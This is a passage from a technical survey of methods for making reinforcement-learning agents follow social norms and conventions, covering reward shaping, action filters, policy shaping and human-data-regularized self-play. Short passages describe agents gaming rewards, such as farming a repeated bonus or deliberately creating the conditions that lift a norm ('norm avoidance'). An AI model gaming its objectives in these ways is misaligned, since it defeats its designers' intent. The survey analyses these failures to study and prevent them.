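where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and leaving that state costs about as much. An agent that goes round in a circle ends with nothing.

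In the example of the dropped papers, walking past earns 10 and stopping to help earns 7. Suppose γ is 1 and the start and end of the walk have a potential of zero. If the designer gives the state "papers gathered" a potential of 5, the agent that helps gains 5 on entering this state and loses 5 on leaving it, so it still ends with 7. A potential of 500 would cancel in the same way, because on any route every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once. All routes from the same start therefore gain or lose the same total, so the best route doesn't change, and the agent still earns more by walking past than by following the norm of helping.

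Ng and colleagues proved this in general. They also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may make the agent's best policy worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who uses extra reward to make an agent give up task reward for a norm therefore has no guarantee that the extra reward preserves the best policy for the task.

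A plain bonus of 4 for gathering papers would be enough to make the agent help. But if the agent received the bonus every time, it could get more reward by dropping the papers and gathering them again. The designer could prevent this by giving the bonus only once for each colleague, but would have to notice the problem first.

The dilemma is less serious than it may sound, because the designer wants to change the policy that the theorem protects, under which the agent walks past the colleague. However, the designer loses a general assurance that the extra reward will have no other effects, and so has to choose the size of the reward and check what the agent does to get it.

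In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora gives another explanation of the limitation. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Wiewiora proved that an agent receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with different Q-values. The potential is therefore like an initial guess. It can direct the agent's early exploration, but with enough experience the agent learns the task's actual rewards.

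An initial guess can still help an agent learn a particular convention. For example, in a longer corridor, the state could include the side the agent is walking on. A potential that is higher on the right leaves keeping right and keeping left equally good in self-play, but it encourages the agent to go right early in training, so the agent is more likely to learn to keep right.

Several projects add norm terms to the reward without the guarantee. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) automatically generates rewards from explicit statements of norms, in a form that works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) adds terms for three principles of human coordination to the reward of agents in a road-crossing game. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes AJAR,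 a system that turns a judgement of the agent's conduct into a number and combines it with the task reward.

### Filters that forbid or force actions

A filter removes forbidden actions from the agent's options, and the agent chooses the most rewarding action that remains. This avoids having to decide how large a penalty to give for breaking a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets, and ghosts normally kill him. After he eats a power pellet, he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each, but the vegan norm forbids eating them.

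The researchers wrote the norm in a formal logic rather than learning it from people, and added rules connecting it to the game. For example, if a ghost is edible and within one cell of the square to the north, moving north counts as eating a ghost. Before each move, a theorem prover works out which actions the norm forbids and removes them. If every action breaks a norm, the program scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and the agent chooses among those with the highest score. The researchers added this filter after training the agent, so they could change the norm without retraining the agent.

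The table gives the results for an agent that had learned to eat ghosts, averaged over 100 games for each condition.

| Norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| No eating ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No eating blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| No eating blue ghosts, keep out of danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

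Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the filter did not harm the agent's performance. The win rate supports this, but the vegan agent scored 292 points (19%) less than the unrestricted one. The ghosts that the unrestricted agent ate were worth 340 points a game, so the vegan agent recovered only a little of what it gave up. A norm that limits reward should lower the score in this way. This is a clearer case of an agent giving up reward for a norm than Clerk World, because the drop in score is close to the value of the forbidden ghosts.

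The rare violations came from gaps in the rules. In one situation, Pac-Man reached a power pellet and the blue ghost at the same moment. The ghost was not yet edible when he chose his move, so the filter allowed the move. The program recorded each violation, and the researchers used the records to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a norm to keep him away from these places, and he then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. The new norm lowered his score by about 78 points a game and his win rate from 94% to 87%.

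Writing such rules by hand is practical in Pac-Man, which has two ghosts and five possible actions, but it would be much harder for the norms of a workplace. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little instead derive the constraints from demonstrations. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory and always takes it. If demonstrators take different actions, all of those are permitted, and the agent uses reinforcement learning to choose between them. It treats anything it has not observed as forbidden.

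They tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where programs monitored twelve norms, such as not stealing another shopper's cart and not blocking the exit. The first task was to reach the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent inferred an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 states (80%) where it had to make a decision. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of its training, without violating any norms. An ordinary agent needed about 1,500 attempts to do well.

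The comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the demonstrations. They came from a reinforcement-learning agent, not from people, and that agent had trained for 2,500 attempts with a penalty for each violation. The new agent's speed comes mostly from repeating what the first agent had already learned. Scheutz and Little did not compare their method with behavioural cloning, which can also copy demonstrations without further trial and error.

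They acknowledge that an action labelled obligatory may simply be the best one for the task, and many in this experiment probably were. A shopper walking straight to the baskets will take the same step in the same place every time, but nobody would blame one who took another route. The method also doesn't account for how often people do something. If ten people walk down a corridor and all keep right, keeping right becomes an obligation, but if just one of them keeps left, both become permitted and the agent loses the information that most people keep right.

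The agent can also infer more general obligations by comparing demonstrations. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These rules are sensible, but with only two trips, anything both shoppers happened to do could become a rule. A person can at least read the inferred rules and remove the mistakes.

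The method assumes that every action has its intended effect. If someone bumps the agent into a place that no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted actions and no information about how to get back. Behavioural cloning has a similar weakness, though a clone keeps acting. Scheutz and Little suggest that the general obligations, or advice from a large language model, might help the agent recover.

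Blocking forbidden actions has a clear advantage over penalising them because the agent doesn't have to commit violations to learn about them. In the full shopping task, an ordinary agent could commit more than 50 violations per attempt early in training, which would be tolerable in a simulation but not in a real shop. However, blocking puts the norm above any amount of reward, so the designer must write an exception for every case in which breaking the norm would be justified.

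An agent can exploit exceptions to a norm. If a taxi may break the speed limit only when it is carrying an injured passenger, an agent rewarded for arriving sooner might look for an injured passenger so that it can speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn reward. His tests of possible remedies include cases where the agent itself creates the circumstances that cancel a norm, and cases where it could have reached its goal without breaking any norm.

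### Changing which actions the agent considers

In the worlds that Al Nahian and colleagues built, the program listed a few dozen actions at most. In a commercial text adventure, the player types commands freely, and a game such as *Zork* allows around 10¹⁴ commands at each step. Agents for these games often use a language model to suggest a short list of plausible commands, then choose one by its Q-value. The designer can also use a detector to train the language model to suggest fewer harmful commands.

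*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) provides the usual test, a set of 25 text adventures in which people have labelled actions as good or bad. In *Zork*, for example, a player earns points for breaking into a house and stealing from it. The CMPS agent plays these games using policy shaping based on a model trained on everyday moral judgements. The shaping substantially reduced immoral behaviour for a given amount of progress, without reducing progress.

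*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALAD, which applies the detector before reinforcement learning begins. The detector, Delphi, is an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Delphi was too slow to run at every step of a game, so they used it to train a model about a hundredth of its size, which generates candidate commands.

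The small model learns from recorded commands by people and by programs that play the games perfectly. Each command contributes to the model's training loss in proportion to 1 - *P*(bad), where *P*(bad) is Delphi's estimate of the probability that the command is bad in its context. Suppose players in one room steal a painting 80% of the time and leave it alone 20% of the time. If Delphi gives stealing a *P*(bad) of 0.9 and leaving a *P*(bad) of 0, their weights are 0.1 and 1. The model will then learn to suggest stealing about 29% of the time (0.08 / 0.28) instead of 80%. GALAD therefore makes harmful commands rarer but doesn't forbid them. If every recorded player steals the painting, the weighting doesn't help, because the model has no other command to learn.

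The agent then learns to play from the ordinary game reward. The table gives averages over all 25 games, with five runs from each of five starting points. Completion is the percentage of the maximum game score. The last column divides harmfulness by completion, because an agent that gets further in a game has more chances to do harm.

| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion | Harmfulness / completion |
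|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (no moral guidance) | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CMPS (policy shaping) | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ (CMPS with more recorded commands) | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with perfect policy shaping | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% and improved task performance by 4%. The 25% is the fall from 0.44 to 0.33 in the last column. Harmfulness itself fell by 15% compared with CMPS. The 4% is the rise in completion from 3.62 to 3.76 compared with CMPS+. GALAD was also 42% less harmful than CMPS+, which learned from the same recorded commands.

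CMPS+, which adds only recorded commands to CMPS, got a little further but did 46% more harm. Players often win these games by stealing and breaking in.

Adding reward shaping to GALAD reduced completion by about a third and left the agent more harmful. Adding policy shaping made it slightly worse on both measures. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that learning a task and a norm at once is difficult, and that dealing with the norm beforehand is easier. Their results suggest that the detector may instead have been too inaccurate. For reward and policy shaping they used a smaller detector, with fewer than a billion parameters. When they based policy shaping on the games' labels instead, harmfulness fell from 1.26 to 0.45 and completion only from 3.76 to 3.52. This result is an upper bound, because the same labels determined the harmfulness score, but it indicates that policy shaping can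 work well here if the detector is accurate.

The labels are also uncertain. Online workers judged 210 labelled situations in context and agreed with the labels 67% of the time on whether an action was good or bad. Agreement fell to 24% when the type of victim and the severity also had to match, so the harmfulness figures above ignore severity.

It's encouraging that GALAD did less harm while making slightly more progress, but none of the agents completed even 4% of the average game. We can't tell from these results what would happen if an agent could play to the end and had to steal a treasure to win.

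### Correcting an agent after training

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, return to policy shaping, but apply it only after the agent has finished learning. They used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with labels for acts such as killing, deception and stealing. They trained an agent on the game score alone in each of ten games. They also trained a separate classifier for each kind of act, and these classifiers were correct 88.8% of the time on average.

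When the agent has to choose, the program mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(*a*) = (1 - α)*P*agent(*a*) + α*P*classifier(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the final probability of action *a*. *P*agent comes from the agent's Q-values, and *P*classifier is higher for actions less likely to contain the unwanted act. The weight α ranges from 0, where only *P*agent is used, to 1, where only *P*classifier is used. This formula avoids the sign problem of GG-shaped, because probabilities are never negative.

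It is a fairly weak restraint, however. If the agent would attack with a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives attacking 0.1, an α of 0.5 still leaves a 50% chance of an attack. With this α, the probability of attacking never falls below half its original value, whatever the classifier's output.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared their agents with one that acts at random and one trained with an "artificial conscience", which subtracts a penalty from the Q-value of any action that a detector classifies as harmful. Points are given as a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that the random agent scores 100.

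| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained on score alone | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 105.7 |
| Policy shaping after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Policy shaping after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |

They report that setting α to 0.5 reduced violations by 62 points, and conclude that their method outperforms shaping during training. Violations did fall, but only to the level of random choice, and the agent lost nearly half of its points. The agent with an artificial conscience kept 93% of the points with only slightly more violations. The older method looks clearly better for reducing bad behaviour in general.

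Policy shaping after training does better against a specific kind of act. The figures for all violations average several agents, each steered away from one kind of act. With α at 1, the agent steered away from killing did it half as often as the random agent, while the agent with an artificial conscience killed about as often as the random agent. At that setting the classifier made every decision, so the steered agent played no better than chance.

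Steering an agent away from one violation can push it towards another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest this is because deception is often the milder alternative to violence in the games.

The method's main attraction is that a designer can change the norm without retraining the agent, but this also makes it easy to misuse. When the researchers reversed the classifiers' preferences and applied them to the agents with an artificial conscience, violations rose again, and those involving deception and killing came close to the level of agents trained on the score alone.

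## Using a few observations to pick the group's convention during self-play

An agent needs far less human data to fit in with a convention than a detector needs to rate every action. In the corridor, the agent may be able to learn which of the two equilibria the building uses by seeing one person keep right. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a training method on this idea in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. The agent trains by self-play in simulation, while a supervised term pushes its policy towards a few recorded actions of the group it will later join.

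In a small game, the agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that best fits the recordings. This is impractical in a large game, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use the recordings to guide self-play. The agent learns how to play through self-play and needs the recordings only to identify the group's convention. With behavioural cloning, it would have to learn both from the recordings.

### The combined gradient

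At training step *t*, agent *i* adjusts the parameters θᵢ of its policy in the direction

∇OSP(θᵢ) = ∇PG(θᵢ) + λₜ ∇sup(θᵢ, *D*)

∇PG is the policy gradient, an estimate from recent play of the change that would raise the agent's reward fastest. *D* is the set of recorded state-action pairs, and ∇sup is the change that would most increase the probability of the recorded actions. The weight λₜ sets how much the recordings count relative to the reward. When λₜ is 0, the method is ordinary self-play, and when it is very high, the method is close to behavioural cloning.

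Unlike an extra reward, the supervised term doesn't depend on how often the agent visits a recorded state, so the agent can't collect more of it by going round in circles, as the simulated cyclist did with its reward.

The paper also prints a loss for this method, with a sign error:

L = L_PG + λ Σ log π(*s*, *a*)

Here π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes the recorded action *a* in state *s*. The paper defines L_PG as the negative of the estimated reward, so training should minimise the loss. But log 0.9 is -0.11 and log 0.1 is -2.3, so minimising the second term would make the recorded actions less likely. The term needs a minus sign, and its omission is almost certainly a misprint, because the trained agents did move towards the recordings. However, a programmer who copied the equation as printed would get an agent that avoids the group's convention.

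### Basins of attraction

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that equilibrium. In corridor self-play, the boundary between the two basins is the starting policy that keeps right exactly half the time.

Recordings can move the border between the two basins. If both walkers keep right with probability *a*, each walker's reward gradient is 2(2*a* - 1). If everyone in the recordings kept right, the average supervised gradient is 1/*a*. With a weight of 0.2 on the supervised gradient, the border falls from 0.5 to 0.36, so an agent that initially favours the left slightly will still learn to keep right. With any weight above 0.25, the combined gradient is always positive and every run ends on the right.

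Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result in two-player games for a simpler learning rule called best-response dynamics. The players take turns replacing their whole policy with the best response to the other's current policy. The program uses the recordings only once, before learning starts, to replace the starting policy's action in every recorded state with the recorded action.

The theorem requires a property that economists call strategic complements. For example, a firm that makes more cars gives another firm a reason to make more car-washing materials. In a game, the property means that the closer one player's policy is to an equilibrium, the closer the other player's best response is to it. One policy is at least as close to equilibrium A as another if, in every state, it takes either A's action or the same action as the other policy.

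By Theorem 1, if a game has this property and best-response dynamics always settle, recordings from equilibrium A never shrink A's basin, and the recorded action for at least one state enlarges it.

Suppose a longer corridor has three narrow points. Ann can choose a side at each one, but Ben is pushing a trolley and must keep to one side all the way. Ann starts with left, left, right. Ben's best response is left, and Ann's best response to that is left everywhere. If a recording shows someone in Ann's position keeping right at the first point, she starts with right, left, right. Ben then keeps right, and so does Ann. A recording from the third point would have changed nothing, because she already kept right there.

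The proof has two steps:

- Take a starting policy that already leads to A. Overwriting some of its actions with A's brings it at least as close to A. By strategic complements, every later best response is also at least as close as it would have been. When the original policy would have reached A, the overwritten one must have reached it too.
- Take a policy that does not lead to A, and change its actions to A's one state at a time. Once every state has changed, the policy is A itself, so one of the changes must have carried it into the basin. A recording of that state would bring in the policy as it stood just before the change.

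The theorem doesn't specify how many recordings an agent needs or how much the basin grows. It also doesn't cover the method Lerer and Peysakhovich tested, which applies the supervised term during training instead of overwriting the starting policy. They use this method because changing a neural network's policy in one state changes it in others, and the network generalises sensibly only after some experience of the game. They also don't show that their test games have strategic complements.

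### Why the weight should fade

A constant weight can create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. In the corridor with a weight of 0.2, an agent that starts out keeping right less than 36% of the time settles at 14%, where the pull of the recordings balances the reward. In the original game, either walker would score more from there by always keeping left.

Lerer and Peysakhovich give an example in which five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If no agent chooses at random, the only equilibria are all A and all B. If a designer forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, because each scores 3 and would score only 1 by switching. Without the restriction, the lone agent would switch to B and raise its score from 0 to 4.

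If λₜ fades to zero, the reward alone determines where learning can settle, so these extra equilibria disappear. But fading doesn't move an agent out of the wrong basin of attraction. For example, the walker who keeps right 14% of the time will still drift to always keeping left.

Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the weight fixed at 1 in their experiments, so they did not test fading it. The policies still fitted the groups' conventions, and from this the researchers infer that any new equilibria had small basins of attraction.

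Fading the weight would stop the agent from following a norm that lowers its reward. Suppose an agent loses 3 points by stopping to gather a colleague's papers, and the recordings show everyone stopping. An agent trained with a constant weight of 1 will stop a third of the time, and one with a weight of 3 or more will always stop. If the weight fades, the agent goes back to walking past. A constant weight creates a new equilibrium, which is a fault when the designer wants the agent to learn a convention but is what the designer needs for this norm.

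### Traffic, a private code and a stag

In the traffic game, ten agents move around a grid and see only what is near them. An agent scores 1 for reaching its goal, then gets a new one. It loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to phase in the collision penalty because otherwise agents could get stuck never moving.

In twenty self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent scored well in its own group but worse among nine agents that followed the other convention. With 20 observations, two for each agent in the group, the new method reliably led to the group's convention, and its score was close to that of agents trained together. Cloning from the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver.

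In the second game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go to the goal. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, and there are more if a landmark can have several symbols. Agents from separate runs could not communicate with each other.

Each observation of the speaker rules out many codes. Once the agent has seen the symbol for one landmark, 342 of the 6,840 possible codes remain, and after it sees the symbol for a second, only 18 remain. A cloned speaker did well because it only had to learn three symbols. A cloned listener also had to learn to move to each landmark from anywhere, and with fewer than 1,024 observations its scores were too low to appear on the paper's chart. A listener that used self-play to learn to move did well with relatively few observations.

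The third game is a Stag Hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. An agent gets 1 point for stepping on a plant. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each gets 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone gets nothing. Going for the stag instead of a nearby plant is worthwhile only if the partner arrives at the same moment more than one time in five, which rarely happens early in training.

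Ordinary self-play never found joint hunting. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore had to train hunters for the agent to observe using different rewards, which gave nothing for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. After observing these hunters a moderate number of times, new agents often learned to hunt under the original rewards. When paired with a hunter, they scored almost as much as two hunters that had trained together, and more than pairs that had trained together by ordinary self-play.

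*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the same trap in games where the players share one reward, so their interests don't conflict. The worse equilibrium persists because it is risky for one player to leave it without the others. Several older remedies, such as starting agents with optimistic estimates of their reward, push learning towards the equilibrium with the highest reward, whereas recordings push it towards the one the group plays, even if its reward is lower. This helps an agent joining a group of foragers, where an agent with optimistic estimates would wait for the stag alone.

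### Assumptions about the group

All the observed partners in these experiments were trained agents, so the results don't show that the method works with people. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that the group has already settled on a stable equilibrium. A building where nine people in ten keep right isn't strictly at equilibrium, because the tenth person would do better by switching. Recordings from that building would probably still lead the agent to keep right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

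People may also change their behaviour in response to the agent. *NestRL* (2026) uses Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition of a convention, but argues that a robot that assumes its human partner's behaviour is fixed can cause further changes in it, so that the two never settle. An agent that has only seen its partners forage also has no reason to check whether they would hunt. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains an agent with partners that can follow several conventions, so that it learns to find out what its partner can do, then lead where possible and follow where necessary. This was particularly useful when some conventions gave higher rewards than others.

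Finally, everyone's interests were aligned. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave games with partly conflicting interests to future work.

### Learning from actions without their context

State-action pairs can be hard to record. For example, a visitor to England can easily see that cars keep left, but can't easily know everything each driver saw before turning the wheel. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, by Tucker, Zhou and Shah, therefore adds unpaired data, which are recorded actions without the states that led to them.

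They train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the group's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to fool it. The agent's loss has three terms:

L = L_self-play + λ₀ L_paired + λ₁ L_unpaired

The last term is low when the discriminator misclassifies the agent's actions as the group's. This encourages the agent to take each action about as often as the group does.

Knowing these frequencies rules out many policies. With six equally likely states and two actions, there are 2⁶ = 64 policies that always take the same action in a given state. If the group takes each action half the time, only 20 of them fit. The paper concludes that the benefit shrinks as the number of actions approaches the number of states, but by its formula, the share of policies ruled out grows. With six actions, each used in one state, 720 of 46,656 policies fit, or 1.5% compared with 31% for two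 actions, although this still leaves the agent with 720 policies to choose between rather than 20.

The agent can't learn which action belongs to which state from frequencies alone. For example, seen from above, a two-way road has half its cars on each side whether the country drives on the left or the right. Tucker and colleagues found this problem when a network had to adopt another network's code for images of handwritten digits. Without paired data, it copied the code's overall pattern but assigned parts of it to the wrong digits, and eight paired examples corrected this.

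They also tested the method on a game in which a speaker guides a listener to a target, and on one in which three agents have to pull levers in the order of their ID numbers. In the speaker game, given 4,096 unpaired messages and two, three or four paired examples, the method did significantly better than either observationally augmented self-play or cloning. In each of the three domains, for at least one number of paired examples, it matched the other methods given twice as many.

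The unpaired data must be representative. If they contain only a few of the group's actions, the discriminator pushes the agent to use only those, even when they are wrong for the task. The partners were again artificial.

### Tests with human data

In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used a real human convention, the English language. They trained a listener to pick one photograph out of ten from a description, using both human-written captions and self-play with an artificial speaker.

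Using the captions before self-play worked better than using them afterwards. A smaller experiment with an artificial code of ten words shows why. When agents learned four of the words first, self-play gave the others sensible meanings. When they invented a code first, later training corrected the four words but left different words with the same meaning.

In the photograph game, however, training on the captions first and then only through self-play did much worse than alternating between the two. Each round of self-play usually made the listener worse at English, and the next round of captions more than made up for it. Fading the weight to zero can therefore be risky when two agents share a language, because they can drift away from English together without losing any reward, whereas an agent that always keeps right in the corridor has no reason to change.

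Driving provides a closer test of whether a little human data can select a convention. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving, then trained agents by self-play with a constant penalty for departing from it. They tested the agents in new scenes among cars replaying recorded human journeys. The penalty reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of agents that reached their goal from 67.4% to 76.3%. The cloned policy had a similar collision rate, 14.4%, but reached its goal only 44.0% of the time. Cornelisse and Vinitsky leave open whether any conditions guarantee that training with data from an equilibrium will end near that equilibrium.

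In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a faster simulator and about 63 years of simulated driving. They varied the amount of human data and again kept the penalty constant. The table gives the results for agents driving among replayed human drivers. A collision is "at fault" if the agent caused it, and a success means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

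| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Training with 30 minutes of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and using 30 hours did not reduce them further. This would be expected if agents learn to drive through self-play and use the data mainly to settle on a particular way of driving. However, the success rate hardly changed with 30 minutes of data, because more agents left the road.

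The safer agents also drove more slowly, averaging 64 steps to finish instead of 38, and stayed farther from other cars. Some of the reduction in collisions may therefore come from caution that would help with any partner, not from learning a convention. The replayed cars couldn't react to the agent, so the test can't show whether human drivers would understand its behaviour.

The card game Hanabi is a harder test, because players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on elaborate conventions for giving hints. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them with two players. They tested agents with human proxies trained on a much larger collection. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested a related method with live players in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*.

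In two-player Hanabi games with the proxies, where the maximum score is 25, a clone of the released games averaged 2.12 and ordinary self-play averaged 10.16. Self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone averaged 12.76, so the combination again beat both of its parts. But an agent trained as the best response to a clone averaged 19.41, and a method that used no human games averaged 21.04. The small sample of human play therefore improved self-play only modestly, much less than a better training method did without human data.

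## Keeping a strong player close to recorded human play

Driving agents trained by self-play collided less often with replayed human cars when they were penalised for departing from a cloned policy. The same penalty can guide planning, in which a program compares the expected value of its possible moves before choosing one. A designer clones an anchor policy from recordings of many human games, then lets the program depart from it only when the gain is large enough.

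### The price of an unusual move

Suppose the anchor policy takes action *a* with probability τ(*a*), and the program estimates that *a* is worth Q(*a*) on average. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*a*) Q(*a*) - λ Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

The left-hand sum is the expected value, and the right-hand sum is the KL divergence from the anchor, KL(π‖τ). The divergence is zero when the two policies match and grows as π puts more probability on actions that are rare under the anchor. The weight λ converts the divergence into units of reward.

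To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from action *b* to action *a*. For each unit moved, the expected value changes by Q(*a*) - Q(*b*), and the penalty changes by λ[ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) - ln(π(*b*)/τ(*b*))]. At the best policy these changes are equal, because otherwise a shift in one direction or the other would raise the total. So Q(*a*) - λ ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) has the same value for every action. Solving for π(*a*), and choosing that value so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

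π(*a*) = τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ) over all actions. Each action's probability is therefore proportional to its anchor probability times exp(value/λ). If λ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action and the program plays like the clone. If λ is close to zero, it nearly always takes the most valuable action that the anchor allows.

For example, suppose the anchor gives the usual move a probability of 90% and the unusual move 10%, and the moves are worth 1.0 and 1.5 respectively. With λ at 1, the usual move has a weight of 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and the unusual one 0.1 × e^1.5 = 0.45, so the program chooses the usual move 85% of the time.

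| λ | Usual move | Unusual move | Extra value needed for equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 0.23 | about 50% | about 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.22 |

The last column, λ ln(0.9/0.1) or about 2.2λ, is the number of extra points the unusual move must offer to outweigh the convention. The move offers 0.5 extra points, which is well below this threshold at λ = 1 and well above it at λ = 0.1. The threshold rises by about 2.3λ each time the anchor probability of the unusual move falls by a factor of ten. If the anchor probability is zero, the program will never make the move, whatever its value.

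Like a constant weight on recorded actions, a constant λ can keep an agent following a norm that lowers its reward. In the corridor with the dropped papers, walking past earns 3 points more than helping. If the clone helps 99% of the time, the agent will help more than half the time when λ is above about 0.65. But the clone contains no record of disapproval, so if people hop down the corridor as rarely as they ignore a colleague, the agent receives the same penalty for either.

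### Better prediction and stronger play in chess and Go

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* to address weaknesses in both cloning and self-play. Clones of strong chess and Go players predict human moves well but play worse than the people they imitate. Programs that learn by self-play are far stronger, but people often find their moves hard to understand.

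In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method that looks several moves ahead, guided by a human clone that suggested moves and kept the search close to human play. A chess clone of players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves, and adding the search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, the search raised accuracy on professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, the clone with search won more than 90% of its games against the clone alone and still predicted human moves better.

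A likely explanation is that strong players look ahead, while a clone judges the position without doing so. The benefit in chess was larger for stronger players, which fits this explanation. So an agent can sometimes get stronger without playing less like a human, at least until λ is so small that the clone no longer affects the search.

### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them all at once. A unit can support another player's attack or defence. The game is mixed-motive because a player can hardly win without such support, but only one player can take the 18 centres needed for victory.

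In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and communicate only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance. Self-play doesn't teach an agent how people will read its orders. DORA, an agent trained from scratch without human games, played at a superhuman level in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, it did well with copies of itself but poorly with other players.

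Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added an anchor cloned from human games and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. On each turn, the program goes through three steps:

1. A neural network suggests up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program simulates many rounds of choices. In each round it draws a λ for every player, chooses that player's orders with a formula that approaches the one above, and updates its estimate of how well each set of orders does against the others' choices.
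3. The program chooses the agent's real orders using a low λ.

During training, Diplodocus plays against itself in this way and learns to evaluate positions and suggest orders. The anchor stays fixed throughout, so the agent's reference for normal play can't shift as its own play changes.

#### Why λ varies

With a single λ, the model treats everyone as weighing habit against advantage in the same way. Suppose two moves are equally common but one is worth a point less. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives the worse move a probability of 0.005%. With λ at 1, the probability is 27%. If half of the players are of each type, the average probability is 13%, and the model still allows for opponents who almost never choose the worse move. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore treat each λ as a type of player and draw a new λ in each simulated round.

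The final agent set the simulated players' λ to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability, and used 0.0001 for its own orders. It used higher values on the opening turn to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

Scores in this version range from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for switching from an order that people almost always choose to one they choose once in a thousand times is 0.69, more than almost any order could gain. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty is only 0.0007. The program therefore uses human play mainly to predict the other players, some of whom it models as sticking closely to human habits. It chooses its own orders almost entirely by expected score, from a list of plausible orders.

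#### The tournament

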